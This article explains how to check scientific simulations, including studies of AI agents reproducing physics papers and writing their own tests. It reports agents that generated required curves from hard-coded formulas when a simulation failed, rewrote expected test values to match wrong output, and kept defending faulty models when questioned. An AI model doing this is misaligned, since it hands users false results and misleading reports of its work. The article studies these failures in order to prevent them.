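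Hodgkin and Huxley added that tuning would have been extremely difficult, since they usually couldn't predict how changing one equation would affect the result. They calculated each curve step by step and left some unfinished because of the labour. A modeller with a laptop can now run the model thousands of times in an afternoon and pick the inputs that fit best, so a modern match with the spike is weaker evidence unless the modeller records which inputs were free to vary.

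They thought that quite different equations could probably have described the nerve equally well, so they did not take the match as evidence for the molecular mechanism they had in mind.

### Why several weak patterns can beat one strong one

Ecologists constantly face this problem because they can seldom directly measure the inputs to a model of wild animals. They address it with pattern-oriented modelling, which uses several observed patterns at once to design a model, choose between versions of it and set its inputs.

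*Post-Hoc Pattern-Oriented Testing and Tuning of an Existing Large Model*, a study of a field vole simulation, gives the classic example of small mammal populations, which often rise and fall in regular cycles. Many mechanisms can produce these cycles, so a model may reproduce them for the wrong reason. Further patterns narrow the choice of mechanism, such as how the cycles change with the weather, the latitude or the type of predator, and how the animals behave when they are crowded. None of these would be strong evidence alone. *Three questions to ask before using model outputs for decision support* describes each pattern as a filter that rejects unsuitable values.

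The squid fibre shows why this works. Suppose the simulated speed has to match the measured speed to within 10 percent. Since the speed depends on the square root of a/R, where a is the radius and R is the resistivity, the match fixes a/R to within a factor of 1.21. It doesn't limit the radius, because a proportionally larger resistivity can always offset a larger radius.

Now add a crude second measurement, the current along the fibre, good only to a factor of 3. This limits a²/R. The radius is the second combination divided by the first:

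a = (a²/R) / (a/R)

Its error can therefore be at most a factor of 3 × 1.21, or about 3.6, so the tenfold error in the radius now fails the check. The new measurement is far less precise than the old one, but it catches the error because it depends on the inputs in a different proportion. A second measurement that also depended only on a/R would not have caught it.

Checking a simulation against more patterns also makes it less likely that wrong inputs will pass by chance. *Temporal plasticity in habitat selection criteria explains patterns of animal dispersal* compared a simulation with nine patterns from radio-collared animals that researchers had moved to a new area. If a wrong set of inputs had a 50 percent chance of matching each pattern independently, it would match all nine about once in 500 attempts. In practice a chance match is more likely than that because real patterns overlap.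 For instance, how far the animals travelled and how long they took are probably related.

Even a model that matches many patterns still needs to be tested against some that weren't used to tune it, because with enough adjustable inputs a model can fit nine patterns as easily as one.

### Reproducing whole papers

Scientists often begin a project by reproducing a published result, which is a larger-scale baseline check. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents with the same exercise, using 30 tasks from published physics papers on subjects from nuclear physics to quantum optics. Physicists at Peking University first reproduced each paper. The agent received the paper and a list of required outputs, but not the original code, and had to write and run its own simulation. A second AI agent graded the work against the physicists' results.

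Six agents attempted every task three times. The best was OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex, with an overall score of 34 percent:

| Part of the score | Weight | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the method | 5% | 78% |
| Correct code | 30% | 43% |
| Accurate data | 60% | 21% |
| Supplying everything required | 5% | 92% |

A complete reproduction required more than 90 percent on all four parts. No agent managed this on any task.

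Many of the failures were silent. In a task on shaping ultrafast laser pulses, the agent left out one reordering step, which moved the pulse out of the time window and left almost nothing in it. Two parameters describing the pulse's changing frequency were also too large, by factors of 20 and 62. The program still ran to the end. Qiu and colleagues report that agents almost never worked backwards from a strange result and rarely tested intermediate values against known limits or simple cases.

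In another task, an agent replaced a full model of the atomic nucleus with a much simpler one. The total binding energies and the sizes of the nuclei came out reasonably well, but the energies of individual particles were off by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, compared with a tolerance of 0.5 million. If the binding energy had been the only baseline, the wrong model might have passed.

Some agents didn't simulate the phenomenon at all. When one could not get its simulation of a quantum system to work, it generated the required curves from decay formulas with hard-coded constants. The output files had the right format, but some values were wrong by orders of magnitude. This is an extreme form of tuning, and it is a risk whenever an agent knows what the answer should look like.

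The 34 percent figure dates from March 2026, and the models have improved since. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review from September, still cites the PRBench result of no complete reproductions, but *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), published in October, reports a similar test of newer models. Its 93 reproduction tasks are mostly in photonics, antennas and chemistry. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a mean score of 59 percent and 13 tasks (14 percent) fully reproduced. Claude Fable 5.1 fully reproduced 12, with Claude Opus 5 replacing it on tasks it refused. Together, the ten systems tested fully reproduced 22 of the 93 tasks.

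These figures show that complete reproductions now happen but are still uncommon. They don't directly measure progress since PRBench, because the tasks are different and PaperBenchX counts a reproduction as full if the weighted total exceeds 90 percent, even when one part scores lower. In the newest related test, *FrontierPhysics* (2026), agents carry out research projects based on physicists' own work. The best of 26 configurations passed 46 of 168 attempts.

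Agents do much better when they have the original code. On the hardest tasks in CORE-Bench, where they rerun published code, the best score rose from 21 percent in 2024 to 78 percent with a model from late 2025. Princeton University's *CORE-Bench Hard* page now says the benchmark is solved. Having the code probably helps partly because it usually comes with its input values, whereas an agent with only the paper must find, convert or guess them.

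In PaperBenchX, the agents were better at building and running simulations than at showing that the results supported the paper's claim. Of 304 attempts that scored at least 80 percent on both building and running, only 53 counted as full reproductions. In a task about a smartphone with eight antennas, GPT-6 Astra's simulation matched several secondary results but not the main one, which was how well the antennas accept power at the intended frequency. One of the simulation's faults was that it listed a critical length as a reference value but didn't use it in the model. Changing that number would have had no effect, so a correct value in the input file didn't ensure that the model was correct.

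Neither benchmark counts order-of-magnitude input errors separately, so the failure rates cover every kind of mistake. A reproduction can also fail because of a problem in the paper, but both teams reduced this risk by having experts run each task first.

Wu and colleagues recommend validating a single case at each stage before running the full set. They base this on a task in which GPT-6 Astra ran 39 variants of a device for coupling light into a chip. It received full marks for execution, but in one important case its device transmitted less than 5 percent of the light.

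## When AI writes both the code and the tests

When a user asks an agent for a simulation, the agent usually writes tests as well and reports that they pass. Suppose the agent reads a table of thermal diffusivities, overlooks the power of ten in the column heading, and enters 111 m²/s for copper in the solver. It then writes a test that calculates the expected decay time from the correct formula, L²/(π²α), with the same 111. The formula and the solver both give 9.1 microseconds, so the test passes.

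The agent read the table only once and used that reading for both the input and the expected answer, so this test can't catch a misreading. It still looks stronger than a conservation check because it compares the output with a specific time, and a reviewer skimming the file would see an analytical solution and a tight tolerance.

Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent misreads an input in 5 percent of projects. If a colleague reads the source separately to write the test, also errs 5 percent of the time, and makes the same mistake in a quarter of the cases where both err, the code and the test will share a wrong value about once in 1,600 projects. If the agent's reading supplies both values, this happens once in 20. The real benefit of a second reader is probably smaller, since a confusing heading tends to mislead everyone.

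### Tests written after faulty code

Researchers have measured a similar effect in ordinary software. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that tests detected only 14 percent of faults when a language model wrote them after faulty code, significantly fewer than when it wrote them independently. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) reports that detection fell from 25 percent to about 14 percent on short programming problems when the model had seen the code. Even the tests written without seeing the code missed most faults.

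*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) distinguishes effective tests, which fail on the faulty code and pass on the corrected version, from misguided tests, which do the reverse and so help keep the bug in place. When models were given the faulty code, only about 3 percent of their tests were effective. Reasoning models tended to write more misguided tests from faulty code and more effective tests from correct code, perhaps because they follow the code they are given more closely.

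Programmers often judge a set of tests by its coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. A test with a wrong expected value still runs the code and passes, so it counts fully toward coverage.

A clear specification helps only to a limited extent. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), the models received a description of the intended behaviour and inputs that triggered the faults, but their tests detected at most about 30 percent of the faults. All of these studies concern mistakes in program logic, not wrong physical values.

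### The finite-element study

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) provides the closest evidence from simulation. Hamdi and colleagues tested 15 language models on 17 tasks that use the finite-element method, which divides an object into small pieces and solves the equations for all of them together. The tasks included calculating how a plate bends, how a structure vibrates and how a metal hardens as it deforms. Each model had five attempts per task and could not run its code. In a separate exercise, the models wrote tests for the same tasks.

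A test succeeded only if it accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones that the researchers had prepared. The best programmers were often not the best testers:

| Model | Correct programs | Successful tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% | 53.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 74.3% |

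On one version of the plate task, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a correct program in all five attempts, but none of its tests succeeded. Eight other models also wrote no successful tests for it.

Hamdi and colleagues then let six of the models work as agents that could run and revise their code. In 1,020 attempts, the agents completed 926 submissions, of which 249 were wrong. The agents had run some kind of check in every one of the 249 cases. Three AI judges sorted the failures into six overlapping categories, and a fourth model decided the 145 cases where they disagreed:

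| Weakness in the agent's checks | Share of the 249 failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate test coverage | 73.1% | The agent tested only a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape |
| Reliance on generic consistency checks | 70.3% | The agent treated a symmetric matrix as evidence that the whole formulation was right |
| An error shared by the tests and the code | 28.5% | The agent misread a material parameter and used that reading in both |
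| A test changed to fit the result | 12.0% | The agent replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong output |
| Code changed after the last test | 6.0% | A final edit made the accumulated permanent strain negative |
| A tolerance too loose to matter | 4.4% | The tolerance was larger than the expected movement, so a result of zero would pass |

The shared errors occurred in 71 submissions, or about one in 13 of those completed. Their share of each model's failures ranged from 11 of 68 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 16 of 37 for Kimi K3. The example in the table is from Kimi K3. The program passed the tests Kimi K3 wrote for it but failed four of the benchmark's five checks.

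Loose tolerances are the rarest weakness, but they can hide order-of-magnitude errors. Suppose a beam should bend by 0.1 micrometres and the test allows an error of 1 micrometre. A result of 1.1 micrometres passes, although it is 11 times the expected value. Setting the tolerance as a percentage of the expected value avoids this.

The study examined faults in programs, not wrong inputs. The task descriptions specified the material parameters, and the reference programs ran on the same values. Applying the findings to wrong inputs is therefore an inference, but it seems reasonable, because generic checks pass whatever the input value is, and an agent can copy a wrong number into a test more easily than it can repeat a wrong derivation. However, the 28.5 percent figure doesn't measure how often agents use the same wrong input in both code and tests.

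### Graphene in half a second

In the reactor study, an agent's checks and explanations both made a wrong result look correct. In one Claude run, graphene covered the copper in half a second, about 200 times too fast by Chiang and He's estimate. The final stage had three acceptance criteria: coverage had to stay between 0 and 1, the flow of methane had to balance to within 0.3 percent, and switching off the reaction had to reproduce the previous stage. In this run, coverage stayed within its limits and mass balanced almost to rounding error.

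The equation for coverage shows why the limits were no help. If θ is the covered fraction of the copper, then in its simplest form

dθ/dt = a(1 − θ) − bθ

where a is the rate at which carbon covers bare copper and b is the rate at which hydrogen removes it. Starting from bare copper, the solution is

θ(t) = [a/(a + b)] × [1 − exp(−(a + b)t)]

This stays between 0 and 1 for any positive a and b, so the first criterion cannot detect a wrong rate. The final coverage, a/(a + b), is hardly better at detecting one. In the corrected Claude model, a is about 19 times b, so the final coverage is 0.95. Overestimating a by a factor of 200 would raise the final coverage only to 0.9997, but it would make the process 190 times faster.

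The reported coverage of 0.985 was higher than the corrected model can reach. That was a second warning sign, but a weak one, because the constants in one of the GPT models give a final coverage of about 0.985.

Claude went through three versions of the reaction model, each with different faults:

1. The first left out the factor (1 − θ), which slows deposition as the copper fills up, and the removal of carbon by hydrogen.
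2. The second had a reaction boundary that did nothing, a fixed methane level and inconsistent units.
3. The third had an inverted density formula.

Claude defended all three by arguing that the reaction was slow compared with the transport of gas. When the newcomer questioned the half-second result, Claude repeated the argument, elaborated on it, and then argued for the same conclusion in a different way. A person eventually found the faults by checking the equations and code by hand. Chiang and He blame the inverted density formula for the excessive speed, but they report in their failure log that the formula reduced the reaction almost to zero, so the exact cause is uncertain.

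The same argument fits three different faulty models, so it can't confirm that any of them is right. Deliberately changing the simulation was more informative. In one run, GPT had used this argument to explain why the methane level hadn't changed. The newcomer exposed the underlying bug by making the copper artificially thick.

### A separate tester

To make the tests more independent, Hamdi and colleagues divided the work between two agents. A coder wrote the program, and a tester wrote tests from the task description. The tester could run the program but not read its source code, so it couldn't copy the coder's reasoning. It reran its tests on every new version, and only the tester could approve a submission. The coder received written feedback and the names of the failed tests, but not the tests themselves.

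Hamdi and colleagues estimated the chance that three attempts at a task would all succeed. If c of the five attempts succeeded, the estimate is

c(c − 1)(c − 2) / 60

so a task with three successes scores only 10 percent. Averaged over the 17 tasks, Claude Opus 5 working alone scored 77.1 percent. GPT-6 Astra as coder with Claude Fable 5.1 as tester scored 88.8 percent.

The comparison changes both the models and the arrangement, so separation may not account for the whole gain. Neither Astra nor Fable worked alone as an agent in the study. When they answered in one response without running anything, Fable scored 79.4 percent and Astra 68.8 percent. With the roles reversed, the pair scored 84.7 percent. Separation probably helped, but a fair test would compare the same models with the same computing budget, as Hamdi and colleagues recommend.

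In one task, about a rubber-like material, a separate tester found errors that the coder's own check had missed. Fable, the coder, checked its first program against an exact solution and found a difference of only about 10⁻¹¹. Astra, the tester, then tried other loads and shapes, and 7 of its 15 tests failed. Fable corrected one formula, which left four failures. Astra then moved the whole boundary by the same distance, and a point in the middle did not move with it. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative, and the third version passed all 27 of Astra's tests and the benchmark.

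Nearly all the remaining failures were on two tasks: the formulas for one type of triangular element, and a plate problem that requires those formulas. With Astra as coder, the pair failed 6 of 85 attempts, four on the formulas and two on the plate problem. With the roles reversed, nine of the ten failures were on these two tasks. This suggests that a second agent adds little when both tend to fail at the same thing.

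Separating the coder and tester also can't fix a wrong specification that both agents read. If the task description gives copper a diffusivity of 111 m²/s, the coder will use that value, and the tester will calculate the expected decay time from it. If 40 percent of wrong inputs are already in the description, a tester that takes every value from it will miss at least those 40 percent, however good its tests are.

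It is better to withhold the diffusivity from the tester. The user can tell it that the bar is copper, 10 centimetres long and at room temperature, and ask it to find the diffusivity and calculate the decay time itself. The tester may still make the same mistake as the coder, especially if both use the same table, but if it doesn't, its test can reveal the coder's mistake.

### Criteria fixed before each stage

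In 12 percent of the failures in the finite-element study, the agent changed a test, or its interpretation of the result, to accommodate a wrong answer. A simple defence is to set the acceptance criteria before each stage, as the reactor project did, and keep them in a file that the agent can't edit. Chiang and He also recommend writing the specification without AI, including the geometry, equations and operating conditions with their units, and saving a version of the model whenever a stage passes.

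Fixed criteria catch errors only in the quantities they cover, as the reactor's wrong inlet velocity showed. A quick way to find gaps is to check whether any criterion has units. If every criterion is a ratio, a percentage or a limit between 0 and 1, they can all pass when a speed or a time is wrong by a factor of a thousand. Chiang and He also suggest varying the uncertain reaction constants tenfold in both directions and reporting how much the results change.

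If a criterion turns out to be wrong, a person should approve the change and record the reason, so that others can tell a legitimate correction from an agent adjusting the test to fit its output.

### AutoMOOSE's falsification tests

Some systems assign an agent to look for evidence against each result. *AutoMOOSE* (Manna, Chan and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) describes six agents that write, run and analyse MOOSE simulations of changes in a material's internal structure. The last agent, called the Skeptic, accepts a result only if it passes a set of physical tests.

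Their main example is copper, which consists of many small crystals, or grains. When the metal is hot, large grains grow and small ones disappear. If N is the number of grains at time t and N₀ is the number at the start, theory predicts

1/N − 1/N₀ = kt

where k is a constant that depends on temperature. The Skeptic makes four demands of each run:

- The run reaches its intended end time.
- It starts with the requested number of grains.
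- The number of grains never rises.
- A graph of 1/N against time is close to a straight line with a positive slope.

In a benchmark of 25 tasks, AutoMOOSE wrote a valid input file every time. Nineteen simulations finished and showed grain growth, and 15 of those also passed all the physical checks. Manna and colleagues point out that the Skeptic accepted exactly the 15 runs that passed the benchmark's own criteria. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the Skeptic and the benchmark used the same straight-line test.

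The benchmark did uncover an order-of-magnitude input error. In four tasks, AutoMOOSE had used placeholder constants instead of copper's, which made the grain boundaries orders of magnitude too mobile. The Skeptic rejected all four runs, but apparently because they never finished, not because of the wrong constants. According to the table of results, all four had a positive slope and three passed the straight-line test. Manna and colleagues also write that these runs failed at the first step, which is hard to reconcile with the table. The mobility only changes k, and the graph is a straight line for any k, so the placeholder values might have passed with a more robust solver.

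Manna and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations at different temperatures and calculated an activation energy of 0.228 electronvolts from the results, within 1 percent of the 0.230 they had entered. This is good evidence that the system handles the value correctly, but not that the value is right. If a user entered 0.023, the boundaries would move about 25 times too fast at 750 kelvin, and the same analysis would return roughly 0.023.

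The Skeptic uses different tests for a second example, an iron–chromium alloy that separates into two phases at 500 °C. The total amount of chromium must stay constant to within one part in 100,000, the free energy must fall, and the two phases must approach 23.6 and 82.3 percent chromium. The simulation reached 23.9 and 82.6 percent. These target compositions can expose a wrong free energy, as long as the modeller does not calculate them from the formula in the input file. They cannot expose a wrong atomic mobility, because a mobility a thousand times too high would change the speed of separation but lead to the same final compositions.

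### The Judge Agent

Yang (2026), in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, automates a broader set of checks. One agent turns the user's request into a specification with six parts: the region, the equations, the boundary conditions, the starting state, the required outputs and the tolerance. The Judge Agent then applies five gates before anything runs:

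1. The dimensions in the equations agree.
2. The boundary conditions and starting state are complete and compatible.
3. The problem has a single, stable solution, and the chosen method converges to it.
4. The specification describes the right type of problem.
5. The computer can afford the calculation.

A third agent writes and runs the solver. Afterwards, the Judge checks conservation laws, symmetry, physical limits and similar properties of the result.

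Yang tested the system on 134 problems and counted silent failures, which in this study means wrong answers that came without a warning:

| Checks in use | Silent failures | Share of 134 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 42% |
| The five gates | 8 | 6% |
| The gates and the check afterwards | 2 | 1.5% |

The last two failures were both near tipping points, such as the load at which a column buckles to one side or the other.

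Twelve of the problems were used to design the checks, and 50 were deliberately difficult. The most convincing evidence comes from the other 72, which 12 outside scientists submitted from their own research. The system solved 89 percent of these with the Judge and 53 percent without it. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a newer model would probably make fewer errors to begin with.

Yang, the paper's only author, founded the company that develops the system. The paper discloses this conflict of interest. To reduce its effect, a coordinator from outside the company collected the 72 problems before any of them ran, and the scientists compared the results with their own. Independent replication on new problems would still be valuable.

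The system also gives each accepted answer an error bound, a limit on how far the answer can be from the exact solution. The bound assumes that the specification, which an AI model writes, is correct. When Yang submitted 20 ambiguous or incomplete requests, the model wrote wrong equations for four. The paper reports in one place that the Judge caught all four and in another that it caught 75 percent. One case needed clarification from a person, which may explain the difference.

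If the specification gives copper a diffusivity of 111 m²/s, the error bound can be valid even though the answer is worthless. The first gate passes because the dimensions are right. The fifth might catch the mistake by accident, because a diffusivity this high would make the simplest kind of heat solver take a million times as many time steps. A diffusivity that is too low reduces the computation, so the fifth gate would not catch it this way. Yang reports that some faulty specifications were detected because their parameters were physically impossible, so the gates do catch some bad values, though how many depends on the limits they contain.

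### Planting errors in the inputs

A modeller can measure what a set of tests would catch by planting errors on purpose. Song and colleagues used this technique to grade their verifier for MOOSE files. For physical inputs, the procedure is:

1. Run all the tests with the normal inputs, and confirm that they pass.
2. Multiply one input by 10, run the tests again, and record which ones fail.
3. Repeat with a factor of 1,000, then divide by 10 and by 1,000.
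4. Restore the input and move on to the next one.

Step 1 matters as much as the others because a test that rejects everything would catch every planted error but be useless. The rule in the finite-element study is that a good test accepts correct code and rejects faulty code.

The planted error has to go where a real one would enter. Suppose the solver and the test file each contain their own copy of copper's diffusivity. If the modeller changes only the solver's copy, the test fails and so seems able to catch the error. But an agent that misreads the diffusivity table will put the wrong value in both places, and the test will pass. The modeller should therefore change the value in the specification and update everything that depends on it. For AI-written code, the most realistic version is to give a fresh agent the altered specification and have it write both the program and the tests.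 This takes longer but also shows whether the agent notices the bad value.

The table below uses the coverage equation as an example, with constants from one of the GPT models. With these constants, coverage approaches its final value of 0.985 with a characteristic time of 870 seconds. Suppose experiments on the same reactor give a characteristic time of about 900 seconds and a final coverage above 0.9. The modeller accepts any characteristic time within a factor of five of the experimental value, from 180 to 4,500 seconds.

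There are also three internal tests. Coverage must stay between 0 and 1, the carbon on the copper must equal the carbon deposited minus the carbon removed, and the final coverage must match a/(a + b), calculated from the input file.

| Planted change | Three internal tests | Time between 180 and 4,500 s | Final coverage above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Pass (870 s) | Pass (0.985) |
| Deposition constant × 10 | Pass | **Fail** (88 s) | Pass (0.998) |
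| Deposition constant × 1,000 | Pass | **Fail** (0.9 s) | Pass (1.000) |
| Carbon in a full layer × 10 | Pass | **Fail** (8,700 s) | Pass (0.985) |
| Removal constant × 10 | Pass | Pass (765 s) | **Fail** (0.87) |
| Removal constant × 1,000 | Pass | **Fail** (54 s) | **Fail** (0.06) |
| Removal constant ÷ 10 | Pass | Pass (882 s) | Pass (0.998) |
| Area of the copper × 1,000 | Pass | Pass (870 s) | Pass (0.985) |

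The internal tests, including the one that compares the final coverage with an exact formula, pass in every row. Of the two external references, only the time exposes the errors in the deposition constant and the carbon layer, and only the final coverage exposes a removal constant that is ten times too high.

### What an undetected change means

The tests missed the last two changes in the table. To find out why, the modeller has to compare the outputs, because the list of passed tests is the same in each case.

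If no output changes, even in the last digit, the program is probably not using the input. The modeller then needs to find the value the program does use, because checking the one in the file would not help. In the Claude run, for example, the coverage calculation used a fixed methane level instead of the local one.

If the outputs change only slightly, an error in the input does little harm to the present study. Dividing the removal constant by 10, for example, raises the final coverage only from 0.985 to 0.998. But the value remains untested. If someone later used the model with the smaller constant to predict how quickly hydrogen strips graphene from the copper after the methane supply stops, the predicted rate would be ten times too low.

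If an output changes a lot and no test fails, the tests have a gap. An incorrect copper area doesn't affect the covered fraction, but it makes the total deposited carbon a thousand times too large. A modeller who cares about that total needs another test, such as comparing it with the weight of graphene from a real run.

A test that fails on a planted error can detect a change of that size and direction, but the failure doesn't prove that the original value was right. Passing the test in step 1 supports the original value only if the reference comes from outside the code.

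Changing one input at a time also misses errors that cancel. If the deposition constant and the carbon in a full layer are both ten times too large, the characteristic time is 882 seconds and the final coverage is 0.998, so every test passes. A model with 20 inputs needs 80 runs for the single changes in the procedure, and another 760 to test every pair with each input ten times too high or too low. For a slow simulation, the modeller can use a coarse grid and test only the pairs that affect the same reference.

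The modeller should record crashes in a separate column. A planted error that crashes the solver is not silent, but the same error may not cause a crash with a different solver or time step, so the modeller should plant the errors again whenever an agent changes either.
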